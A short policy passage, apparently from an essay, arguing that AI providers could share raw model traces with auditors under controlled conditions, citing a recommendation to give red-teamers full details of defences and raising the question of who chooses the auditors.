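A provider can give auditors raw traces under controlled conditions without publishing them. Nasr and colleagues recommend that companies give human red-teamers full details of the defences they are testing, and the same reasoning supports giving auditors the traces. Limiting access to auditors would preserve most of the protection that hiding traces gives against competitors and strangers. But the provider would decide who gets to check its claims, unless an independent body chose the auditors.
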